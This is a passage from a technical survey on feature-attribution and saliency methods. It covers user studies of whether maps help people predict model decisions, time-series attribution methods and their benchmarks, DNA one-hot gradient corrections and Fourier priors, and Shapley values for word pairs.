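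Settings that clean up a map can also hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 1,735 photographs that both classified correctly. The structural similarity between their gradient maps averaged 0.239. It rose to 0.377 when they used Guided Backprop for the ordinary network and kept gradients for the other, which could make it easier for a viewer to conclude that the two networks work alike.

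The way a map is displayed also affects how people judge it. Many programs show only the absolute size of each score, rescaled to a fixed range. This makes the gradients of the edge detector and model B look the same, although one model subtracts the pixels and the other averages them. Zhao and colleagues showed people Grad-CAM maps as plain masks, contour lines or heatmaps, and found that the format affected whether people thought the map fitted the object. People were also more likely to approve of maps in which most scores were either very high or very low.

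### Can people predict what the model will do?

User studies often measure something other than how well people understand the network. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw the highlighted part of a picture and named the object. This tests whether people can recognise the object from that region, but the network may have used something else. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) scores people separately on naming the correct bird and on naming the bird the network chose. Only the second score measures whether people can anticipate the network's mistakes.

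The best-controlled evidence comes from Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They showed 200 people curves of 200 time points, each with a peak or a valley hidden among random ups and downs. A simulated AI assigned curves with a peak to class A and curves with a valley to class B. A heatmap marked where the peak or valley was, but not which of the two it was. After 20 practice curves with feedback, the participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 more.

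Each participant saw maps with the same level of correctness. The researchers made maps less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways, so the good and bad maps looked equally smooth and convincing.

| Share of the highlighted region in the right place | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | not quoted here |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
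| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%. A shift of 9 points, on a feature 30 points long, made the maps nearly useless, yet 40% of the people who saw those maps still felt they understood the AI. The difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

Even fully correct maps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Participants' ratings of the maps were related to their prediction accuracy when the maps were fully correct, but mostly unrelated otherwise. Since everyone saw some kind of map, the study can't show whether a bad map is worse than none.

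Bhusal and colleagues measured only opinions. They showed 65 graduate students gradient maps from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one that also blurred its internal feature maps. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08, 2.99 and 3.33 respectively, and their trust in the classification was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. Shown the three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the blurring network easiest to understand.

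These ratings show that the students liked cleaner maps, but not that they understood the networks better. They trusted the blurring network most, although it was less accurate than the ordinary network on ordinary test images. It resists deliberate attacks far better, but the students could not have learned that from the maps.

Earlier studies also found limited benefits. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong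 as when they were right.

### Shortcuts, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) compared methods on three practical problems. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Participants saw pictures with the network's decision and a map, then predicted its decisions for new pictures without maps. In the first problem, the network told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. In the third, it confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the researchers chose pictures so that it was wrong on half of them.

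The table shows accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who trained without maps. Above 1, the maps helped.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

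Maps were most useful for detecting the shortcut. After the last training session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the decisions, while people who had seen no maps predicted 63%. Snow and grass cover large areas, so a coarse map loses little information and is easier to read than a speckled one. The relevant details in the leaves were thin veins and edges, and the gradient did as well as any other method. But the methods differed little on the leaves, so this is only weak evidence that fine details require fine-grained maps.

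No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both species, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. The highlighted regions of the two classes did look most alike in this task, but there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible. According to Baer and colleagues, participants in a study by Nguyen and colleagues often spotted errors even when the maps located the object poorly, probably because they recognised it themselves.

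The methods with the best deletion scores were not the most useful, and some were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores predict usefulness poorly. This may be partly because the deletion test favours scattered maps. Baer and colleagues directly controlled how correct their maps were, and found that large errors do matter.

Maps may also be unsuited to some of these problems. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review, reports that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than saliency maps did, and that maps designed for a particular application did better than standard ones.

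### Is an intuitive map a better map?

One argument for smooth, intuitive maps, that they are meant to inform people, is partly right. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, as Colin and colleagues point out, but nobody could learn anything from it. How much detail is useful depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list without false leads, with a scientist, who has time to discard false leads and would rather not miss a real one.

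An "intuitive" map can mean one that is easy to read or one that is easy to believe. A map is easy to read if viewers can tell which scores are high. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for describing attribution methods, uses the term "perceptual correspondence" for the related requirement that the pattern people see should reflect the actual scores. Smoothing or a better colour scale can make a map easier to read.

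People readily believe a map that agrees with what they already think, so believability is a poor goal for an attribution method. The husky maps were useful because they contradicted the assumption that the network relied on the animal. If a developer adjusted the method until its maps outlined the animal, viewers would rate the maps higher, but the maps would no longer warn them that the network relied on something else.

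A separate test is needed to show whether smoothing leads people to correct beliefs about a model. Colin and colleagues compared different attribution methods, and Bhusal and colleagues compared different networks, so neither study isolates the effect of smoothing. An experiment could isolate it by giving people either the raw or the smoothed version of the same maps and having them predict the network's decisions for new pictures, including wolves on grass and huskies in snow. If people predicted better with the smoothed maps, those maps would be better for that purpose, even if they were less accurate pixel by pixel.

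## Time series

Successive values in a recording are often more strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels, so most of the difficulties with photographs also arise with time series. Time also has a direction, so an early value may affect a forecast directly or only through the values that follow it. Effects can be delayed. For example, a drug given at nine o'clock may lower a patient's blood pressure at ten and set off a model's alarm at noon, and a single score for the dose doesn't show which of the later outputs it affected.

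Most recordings have several channels, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and the map needs a score for each channel at each time step. Researchers can merge the scores of a pixel's three colours because they describe the same spot, but merging the scores for heart rate and blood pressure would hide which one the model used. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues published an early benchmark of attribution methods for time series in 2020. According to *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark showed that saliency maps did not reliably identify the important features over time because they mixed up the time and feature axes.

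Sometimes the signal lies in a frequency rather than in the value at any one moment. Suppose a model has to detect a vibration that repeats every 10 steps and can start anywhere in its cycle. Across examples, the vibration is positive as often as negative at each moment, so no single value covaries with the correct answer, and an association map would be blank. In other recordings, the decisive event is a spike one sample long, which smoothing would spread over neighbouring samples.

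### Direct and mediated effects

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, has a minimal example. Two successive values are linked by

x(2) = δx(1) + ε

where ε is noise that is independent of x(1). Three models forecast the next value:

- f₁ = βx(2)
- f₂ = βx(2) + γx(1)
- f₃ = βx(2) + γ(x(2) − δx(1))

If x(1) rises by one unit in the world, x(2) rises by δ, and f₁ rises by βδ. This effect is mediated, because it passes through x(2). The direct effect is the change in output when someone raises the recorded value of x(1) by one unit and leaves x(2) unchanged. It is zero for f₁ and γ for f₂.

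The paper uses f₃ in a second scenario without noise, where x(2) equals δx(1) exactly. The bracket is then always zero, so f₃ gives the same forecasts as f₁ on all real data, like the bank's manipulated lending model. But the derivative of f₃ with respect to x(1) is −γδ.

A score for x(1) counts as correct if it is zero for f₁ and f₃ and above zero for f₂. The table gives the average size of the score for eleven methods. ShapTime and TimeSHAP adapt Shapley values to sequences, and TS-MULE adapts LIME. The last three methods are explained below.

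| Method | f₁ (correct: 0) | f₂ (correct: above 0) | f₃ (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, standard and temporal | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT, WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

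Only Dynamask was right about all three models, and only narrowly. Its score of 0.01 for f₂ counted as a success, while TS-MULE's score of 0.01 for f₁ counted as an error, so a slightly higher threshold would reverse both results. FIT and WinIT gave x(1) a score of zero for all three models, which a method that always returned zero would also do.

The paper argues that SHAP credits x(1) under f₁ for both marginal and conditional removal. Its own table contradicts this for marginal removal, since Kernel SHAP scored 0.00, as it should for an input with no weight. The argument holds for conditional removal, where x(1) receives ½βδx(1) if the average is zero, because x(1) helps to predict x(2).

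Whether a mediated effect should count depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the first reading is lost needs the direct effect. A doctor looking for the early event that led to an alarm may need the total effect, because treating the patient at the first time step would also have changed the second value. The attribution for f₁ should then be βδ, not zero.

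### Does exact dependence remove every direct effect?

The paper bases its conclusions on two conditions. "On-manifold evaluation" requires the same scores for any two models that agree on all real data. "Conditional separation" requires a score of zero for any input that has no further relation to the output once the other inputs are known.

When the dependence between x(1) and x(2) is noisy, conditional separation works as intended. Once x(2) is known, x(1) gives no more information about f₁ but does give information about f₂. When the dependence is exact, knowing x(1) fixes x(2) and therefore the output of f₁, so the rule that gives x(1) a score of zero also gives x(2) zero. The map is then blank even though the forecast changes from one series to the next. The diagram still has an arrow from x(2) to the forecast, which the paper's definition doesn't allow.

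On-manifold evaluation leads to a similar difficulty. The model βδx(1) does not depend on x(2), but it agrees with f₁ whenever x(2) = δx(1), so on-manifold evaluation requires the two models to have identical maps. The maps therefore cannot show that βδx(1) uses the first value and f₁ uses the second. Conditional Shapley values satisfy on-manifold evaluation by splitting the credit equally, but they violate conditional separation.

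The required score also changes abruptly when slight noise is added. If ε has any variance, f₁ and f₃ disagree on real data, and x(1) has a direct effect in f₃. Successive ECG samples have a correlation of about 0.99, so real data are usually close to exact dependence without reaching it. Measuring the size of the effect would be more useful. In f₃ the extra term equals γε, so with γ = 0.5 and noise of 0.01 it typically changes the forecast by 0.005, which few users would care about.

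Another flaw in the formal definition of a direct effect is that it also holds the model's other forecasts fixed. If a model predicts the values for both tomorrow and the day after as multiples of x(2), each forecast determines the other, so under this definition x(2) again has no direct effect on either.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes replacing the usual map with a table that has one entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and time. The table would record delayed effects and interactions between channels. With 10 variables and 48 time steps, it would have 4,800 entries for each forecast step, so people would need a summary. The paper leaves open how to calculate entries that satisfy both conditions.

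### Generators, windows and single cells

FIT (2020) scores one feature at one time step:

1. Run the model on everything observed so far.
2. Treat the feature as unobserved and draw a replacement from a generator, which has learned to predict missing values from observed ones.
3. Run the model again and compare the two predictions.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c · log(p_c/q_c)

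where p and q are the class probabilities before and after the replacement. If the probability of an alarm falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23. It is never negative, so the score doesn't show whether the value raised or lowered the alarm. WinIT (2023) combines the changes in predictions over a window of later steps, so that a value can get credit for a delayed effect.

The score depends on which values the generator uses. Suppose each value in a series depends only on the one before it, with a correlation of 0.99. A generator that uses only the previous value can predict the current one with an error of about 2% of the variance, and one that also uses the next value can roughly halve that error. Either way, replacing a single value changes little, as with a pixel that can be predicted from its neighbours.

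TimeSHAP calculates Shapley values for whole channels, whole time steps or single cells (one channel at one time step), and prunes long sequences to reduce computation. WindowSHAP groups adjacent time steps into windows. Dividing 3,600 ECG samples into 12 windows leaves only 4,096 combinations to consider, but the map can't show which part of a window mattered.

TempShap, from October 2026, always uses single cells. It starts with every cell set to its feature's average, restores the cells in random order, and records how each one changes the value of

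v(S) = −(y − ŷ_S)²

where y is what actually happened and ŷ_S is the forecast with only the cells in S restored. Suppose y is 10 and the forecast with no cells is 6. A cell that raises the forecast to 9 scores 15, because the squared error falls from 16 to 1. If the next cell raises it to 12, that cell scores −3. The method therefore explains the error of a past forecast and can't explain a forecast whose outcome is still unknown.

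TempShap repeats each random order of cells in reverse and averages the two results. For a linear forecaster, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because the squared error contains only terms for single cells and pairs of cells, and each cell in a pair comes first in one of the two orders.

Zhao and colleagues planted signals in two features, centred 9.5 and 17.5 steps into a 24-step window. TempShap estimated the centres at 9.7 and 17.0. This is a good result, but the artificial data had no correlation from one time step to the next, so the test left out one of the main difficulties of real series. On real data, most profiles over time were nearly flat.

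In the more informative redundancy test, two features were noisy copies of one signal, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing cells one at a time credited the pair with 50% of its joint value, because each copy could replace the other. TempShap credited it with 104%. When the players were whole features instead of cells, exact Shapley values credited the same pair with 347%. A pair's credit can differ from its joint value because the completeness property fixes the total for all players but not the share of any group.

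Another test deleted cells in order of their importance to forecasts of weather, transformer temperatures and exchange rates. It used three kinds of network, each trained three times. PAX-TS, the main competing method, measures the effect of small local changes.

| Replacement for deleted cells | Runs in which TempShap beat PAX-TS | Runs in which TempShap beat one-at-a-time removal |
|---|---|---|
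| Average value | 24 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Value expected from the remaining cells | 3 of 27 | 11 of 27 |

Part of the early advantage came from the signs of the scores. TempShap first deleted the cells that reduced the error, and the remaining cells then made the model's predictions worse. The second row shows how much the result depended on filling the gaps with averages, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge.

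### Learned masks and the continuity penalty

Dynamask (2021) learns a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature at each time step, using penalties that keep the important area small and the mask continuous in time. It replaces the masked values with substitutes such as a moving average of the series. This works for spikes, since a five-step moving average reduces a one-sample spike to a fifth of its height. But the moving average of a straight line is the same line, so this replacement can't remove a steady trend.

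Later methods changed the replacement or the way the mask is learned. Extrmask learns the replacement values together with the mask, and ContraLSP uses contrastive learning to make them more realistic. TimeX trains an interpretable substitute for the model. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, describe the current version of TimeX++:

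1. A network gives each cell a probability π of belonging to the explanation.
2. The program draws a mask from these probabilities and fills the excluded cells with noise drawn from the dataset.
3. A second network turns the result into a realistic series.
4. Training adjusts both networks so that the classifier gives the new series the same label as the original.

The training objective also includes the penalty

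(1/TD) · Σ |π_{t,d} − π_{t+1,d}|

for T time steps and D channels. This is total variation along the time axis. Zheng and colleagues justify it by arguing that meaningful features usually occupy continuous stretches and not isolated spikes.

An isolated stretch adds the same amount to this sum regardless of its length. Marking ten separate heartbeats therefore adds ten times as much as marking one long stretch that covers all ten, so the penalty favours filling the gaps between repeated events. The benefit of the penalty is uncertain because the ablation experiments removed four other parts of the method but not this one.

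The table shows how well four methods found planted patterns in artificial data, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | WinIT | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | 0.752 | 0.220 | 0.507 | 0.891 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.576 | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.847 |
| LowVar | 0.869 | 0.139 | 0.167 | 0.947 |

TimeX++ did best here, but Integrated Gradients, which does not account for time order, beat both older methods designed for time series. These results are for a transformer classifier. With a convolutional network, Integrated Gradients beat TimeX++ on FreqShapes, 0.991 to 0.913.

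### Why tests underrated signed scores

Integrated Gradients did poorly in many earlier comparisons. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, trace this to tests that remove all the important values at once. Suppose two values contribute +0.3 and −0.3 to a probability, and two others contribute +0.1 and +0.05. A correct ranking by size puts the first two at the top, but removing them together leaves the probability unchanged. If a worse ranking puts the two small positive values at the top, removing them lowers the probability by 0.15, so the worse ranking scores higher.

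Their alternative, the cumulative prediction difference, removes the values one at a time and adds up the changes:

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

where x_k is the series without its k highest-ranked values and F returns the class probabilities. In the example, counting only the one probability, the correct ranking now scores 0.6 and the worse one 0.15. A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the lowest-ranked values first and should stay small.

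The table shows results for using MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, to predict deaths. The first two rows use the same scores, ranked in different ways.

| Ranking | Predictions unchanged after removing 10% of values at once (lower is better) | CPD over 50 removals (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, by size | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| Integrated Gradients, by signed score | 85.5% | 0.248 |
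| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |

This is convincing evidence that the older test rewards maps for grouping scores of the same sign. In a fuller comparison using CPD, Dynamask scored 0.052, WinIT 0.020 and FIT 0.015. The companion measure also showed that values Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked as unimportant could still change the prediction considerably, apparently because these methods gave no importance to values that lowered the predicted class's probability.

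But CPD has its own bias. For a linear model with two class probabilities that add up to 1, CPD equals twice the sum of |wᵢxᵢ| over the deleted values if they are set to zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero ranks the values by |wᵢxᵢ|, so no other method can score higher on such a model. In a nonlinear network, erratic responses to the gaps left by deletion also add up instead of cancelling.

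TIMING is a version of Integrated Gradients. The standard method scales the whole series up from zero at once, which preserves the relations between moments and may create series unlike any in the training data. TIMING scales up only randomly chosen segments and keeps the other values unchanged. It accumulates the gradients for the scaled values and averages over many choices of segments. To save time, it draws new segments at each step along the path instead of repeating the whole calculation for each choice.

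For f = x(1)·x(2) at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each value ½. Fading in x(1) alone gives x(1) a score of 1, because x(2) stays at 1. If TIMING fades in the other value half the time, each value scores 0.75 on average. These scores add up to 1.5, but the output changes by 1, so they aren't complete. For a linear model, TIMING gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients, so it would also give x(1) a nonzero score in f₃. TIMING also creates artificial jumps where the segments it keeps meet the segments it shrinks.

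The evidence that segments help is mixed. When deleted values were set to zero, choosing individual points at random raised CPD on MIMIC-III from 0.342 to at most 0.354, and choosing segments raised it to 0.366. When deleted values were replaced with averages, Integrated Gradients scored 0.172 and TIMING scored 0.177, a difference well within the margin of error. On Boiler, a dataset for detecting mechanical faults, TIMING more than doubled the score, from 0.752 to 1.578.

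### Heartbeats divided into named waves

A cardiologist reads a heartbeat as a series of waves. The P wave appears when the upper chambers activate, the tall QRS complex when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave when the lower chambers recover. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) uses these waves as the units of attribution and describes each one with a few features, such as its level, trend and peak. To remove a feature, it draws a replacement value from a reference group, by default healthy heartbeats, and generates a new wave that has this value and joins smoothly onto the rest of the signal. It then calculates Owen values, which treat the features of each wave as a group.

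Menadjiev and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the scores and the model's response to removing each region. In one test they used generated replacements like GRAIL's own, and in the other they used a neutral replacement that need not look realistic. The table compares GRAIL with the best of twelve other methods in each test.

| Dataset | GRAIL, generated | Best other, generated | GRAIL, neutral | Best other, neutral |
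|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Heartbeats from two ECG databases | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| LUDB, another ECG database | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| FordA, an industrial sensor | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |

GRAIL won all the comparisons in which the test removed evidence the way GRAIL does, and none of the others. Menadjiev and colleagues say it performed close to the other methods on real ECGs under the neutral test, but eight of the twelve did better on the heartbeats in the second row. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also poorly calibrated. A realistic test is still more relevant to how the model handles patients' data, but these results don't show that GRAIL's replacements were realistic enough.

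Its practical advantage is that it can score a patient's age and sex on the same scale as the ECG waves, which a map of the ECG alone can't do. For a model that detects a thickened heart wall, age had an average score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and ranked first for 62.5% of patients.

GRAIL can also compare channels. Given three ECG leads, which are voltages measured between different points on the body, it assigned 40% of the total attribution to lead V1 and 24% to lead II. This agrees with the usual clinical criterion, which uses V1 but not lead II. The calculation took 39 times as long with three leads as with one.

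None of these waves would help if the evidence were a vibration throughout the recording. In that case, GRAIL can describe a region by its energy in several frequency bands. C-SHAP, a related method, scores components such as the trend and the high and low frequencies instead of positions. Its map can show that a model relies on fast vibrations, but not when they occur.

### Tests that favour one class

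In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) hid one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend) in each 150-step series of random noise. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps), which gave eight datasets. They trained two kinds of network on each dataset and made attribution maps with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

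The evaluation used two measures of map quality. Overlap measures how well the high scores coincide with the hidden pattern. The degradation score compares removing the lowest-ranked values first with removing the highest-ranked values first, and is high if the second order lowers the class probability faster. By overlap, the maps were better for the class with the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. By degradation, they were better for the other class in six of the eight. The correlation between the two measures for individual series averaged between −0.18 and 0.29, depending on dataset and class.

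The overlap and degradation scores can conflict sharply, as they did for one network that distinguished weak waves from strong ones. Its Integrated Gradients maps had a higher overlap score for strong waves (0.26) than for weak ones (0.17), but a much lower degradation score (−0.07 compared with 0.78). This may be because a two-class network must put even a series without any pattern into one of its classes. If it chooses the strong class, deleting a strong wave hardly lowers that class's probability, however good the map is. Reporting both scores for each class would reveal this problem, which an average over classes can hide.

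The overlap test is also biased, because it assumes that the network uses the whole pattern. Baer and colleagues suspect that, for level shifts, the scores were concentrated when the level changed. A network can recognise a shift from its edges, so such a map may be faithful even though it covers little of the pattern.

### When temporal smoothness helps

In *TimeREISE*, Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed (2022) favor smooth maps, arguing that isolated spikes are ambiguous and harder to read, especially in long recordings with many channels. They concede that smooth maps may do worse in insertion tests. Their method adapts RISE by masking each channel separately and combining coarse and fine masks.

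An earlier benchmark, *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), measured roughness as the average absolute difference between successive scores. Dynamask's maps were among the smoothest. The benchmark also tested how well each map ranked the values, by starting from a series of zeros and restoring the highest-scoring values until 90% of the predictions matched the originals.

| Dataset and method | Roughness | Share of values needed |
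|---|---|---|
| Handwriting movements, Dynamask | 0.0014 | 55% |
| Handwriting movements, Integrated Gradients | 0.0369 | 12% |
| FordA, Dynamask | 0.0159 | 50% |
| FordA, Integrated Gradients | 0.0858 | 70% |

The smoother map was much worse for handwriting but better for the industrial sensor. Mercier and colleagues attribute part of Dynamask's weakness to smoothing, which adds less important values to the highlighted set. Dynamask's scores are also nearly all 0 or 1, so they rank values poorly even without smoothing.

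They also used artificial series in which a single abnormal value could change the label. With the map made by removing one value at a time, 2% of the values (3 of 150) were enough to match 95% of the predictions. Dynamask needed 5%, about 8 values, as one would expect if it also marked the spike's neighbours. But the rougher gradient map needed 76%, so roughness alone doesn't make a map good at finding spikes. TimeREISE had the best deletion and insertion scores of six methods on the same kind of data, even though its masks are partly coarse.

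A five-step moving average, applied to the weights of simple linear detectors, shows what smoothing can hide.

| What the model detects | Correct weights | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Average level | equal throughout | unchanged except at the ends |
| Slow trend | rise steadily from negative to positive | unchanged except at the ends |
| Onset | jump from −0.2 to 0.2 between two steps | rise over five steps of 0.08 |
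| One-sample spike | 1 at one step | 0.2 at five steps |
| Wave with a period of 10 steps | alternate between positive and negative | same shape, 65% of the height |
| Wave with a period of 5 steps | alternate between positive and negative | zero throughout |

Smoothing works well for levels and slow trends because the correct weights are already smooth, so averaging removes random errors without shifting attribution to the wrong time steps. For an onset, a continuity penalty based on absolute differences is safer than a moving average because it allows sudden jumps. Neither works for the weights of a fast oscillation, where scoring frequency bands would be better.

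The smoothing window has to be much shorter than the event that matters. In an ECG with 360 samples per second, a five-sample window lasts about 14 milliseconds, which is short compared with a QRS complex of about 100 milliseconds. A two-second window would usually average several heartbeats together, so a doctor could no longer tell from the map which one was irregular.

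## Gene sequences, text, graphs and climate grids

Inputs can be adjacent in an array without being related. In a table of gene activity, for example, the columns may be in alphabetical order. The first and last columns of a global climate grid are at opposite ends of the array but next to each other on the Earth. A method that encourages neighbouring inputs to have similar scores should therefore define neighbours by measured dependence between the inputs or by known structure, rather than by array layout.

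### One-hot coding and impossible gradients

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical bases, written A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding to short patterns of these letters, known as motifs. Biologists train networks to use a DNA sequence to predict where a protein binds, then use attribution maps to find the motifs.

Adjacent letters in a gene sequence predict each other only weakly, so correlation is a poor reason to expect smooth scores. A better reason is that a motif is about 6 to 20 letters long, so high scores should come in short runs. Even within a motif, the scores can differ, because a protein may require a particular letter at one position and tolerate any letter at the next.

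Networks usually take DNA as input in one-hot coding, which represents each letter by four numbers, with A as (1, 0, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The four numbers always add up to 1, but the gradient includes the effect of raising all four at once. No DNA sequence corresponds to such a change, so the training data do not determine how the network responds to it.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part of the gradient by subtracting the average over the four letters:

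corrected gradient for letter a = G_a − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4

Suppose the sequence has an A at some position and the gradient there is (5, 3, 3, 1). The average is 3, so the corrected gradient is (2, 0, 0, −2). The correction leaves the predicted effect of changing A to C at −2 (3 − 5 before, 0 − 2 after), but lowers the score for the A from 5 to 2.

Bordt and colleagues applied the same projection to images, where it requires an estimate of the data manifold. Here the constraint is known exactly, and the correction takes one line of code. On artificial sequences with known motifs, the correction consistently brought the maps closer to the correct answer.

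Majdandzic and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradient and the directions that keep the sum at 1. It exceeded 30° at about 20 to 40% of positions, 45° at 10 to 20%, and 60° at 5 to 15%. Gradients in random directions would exceed these angles 39%, 18% and 6% of the time. The alignment is therefore hardly better than chance, although the researchers conclude that the networks' functions mostly align with the valid directions.

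The correction is limited because a position that is half A and half C also satisfies the constraint, yet never occurs. In silico mutagenesis avoids both problems by replacing one letter at a time and running the network again, though a sequence of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 extra runs. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, add that no map of separate scores can show how motifs cooperate or how their spacing matters. As its subtitle indicates, *Position* (2026) criticizes the evaluation of such methods in genomics as too anecdotal.

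### A penalty on high frequencies

Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, in *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models*, built the expected length of a motif into training. At each step, they compute the gradient map, smooth it slightly and take its Fourier transform along the sequence. They then add a multiple of this penalty to the prediction error:

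penalty = 1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ

Here mᵢ is the share of the map's Fourier magnitudes at frequency i. The weight wᵢ is 1 up to a cut-off and declines gradually above it. They set the cut-off by assuming that no motif is shorter than 6 or 7 letters, so the penalty is high when scores fluctuate over shorter distances than that.

In a test on artificial sequences with known motifs, the average share of the scores on the motifs rose from 22% to 66%. For real DNA, the maps were compared with binding sites from separate experiments. Binary networks predict only whether a stretch of DNA is bound or accessible, while profile networks predict the strength of the experimental signal at every letter. A value of 1 in the last column would mean that the highest-scoring letters were exactly those at the binding sites.

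| Network and task | Share of scores at binding sites, without → with penalty | Ranking of letters, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Profile, binding of three proteins | 0.689 → 0.787 | 0.598 → 0.630 |
| Profile, accessible DNA | 0.236 → 0.298 | 0.215 → 0.256 |
| Binary, binding of three proteins | 0.806 → 0.830 | 0.644 → 0.647 |
| Binary, accessible DNA | 0.272 → 0.281 | 0.235 → 0.229 |

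The gains on real DNA were much smaller than on artificial sequences, and one ranking became slightly worse. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to secondary motifs, which lie outside the binding sites but help a binary network make predictions. They found such motifs in the highlighted regions. If they are right, a faithful map should highlight these motifs too, and so should not match the binding sites exactly.

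Unlike the pixel smoothness prior, the Fourier penalty did not reduce accuracy. The best binary networks became 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate, and networks with different starting weights had more similar maps. When Tseng and colleagues instead penalised every difference between the attributions of adjacent letters, as Erion and colleagues had done for pixels, the predictions became worse than with no penalty. Tuning the strength of this total-variation penalty recovered much of the accuracy but lost most of the improvement in the maps. The penalty grows with every motif, since each has two edges, so it favours networks that find fewer motifs. The Fourier penalty can be near zero however many motifs there are.

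The Fourier penalty still excludes some correct maps. Regulatory DNA often contains more G and C than its surroundings, and a network can use this difference by counting letters. Its gradient is then positive for G and C and negative for A and T, so the scores alternate irregularly along the sequence. In simulations, the penalty made networks rely less on this count even as the count became more informative. That suits a biologist looking for motifs, but the smooth map is not evidence that the count is uninformative.

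### Words that belong together

Adjacent words often predict each other, as "San" and "Francisco" do. Replacing either word with one that is likely in context barely changes the text, so both can score near zero even when the name determines the model's output. Giving the whole name one score is more useful.

"Not good" is different. Suppose a model rates how positive a review is, and someone removes one or both words from "The food was not good":

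| Words present | Rating |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| only "good" | 1 |
| only "not" | −0.2 |
| both | −1 |

The Shapley value of "good" is ½(1 − 0) + ½(−1 + 0.2) = 0.1, and that of "not" is ½(−0.2 − 0) + ½(−1 − 1) = −1.1. The signs are opposite because "not" reverses the meaning of its neighbour. Averaging the two scores would give each word −0.5 and hide which word made the review negative. The phrase's total of −1 is easier to interpret than either score, because the 0.1 for "good" averages a large positive effect and a large negative one.

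Words that belong together need not be adjacent. In "Not one of the dishes we ordered was good", seven words separate "not" from "good". A three-word window would miss the connection, but a grammatical analysis would show it. Owen values can use the resulting phrases as groups, just as they use regions of a picture.

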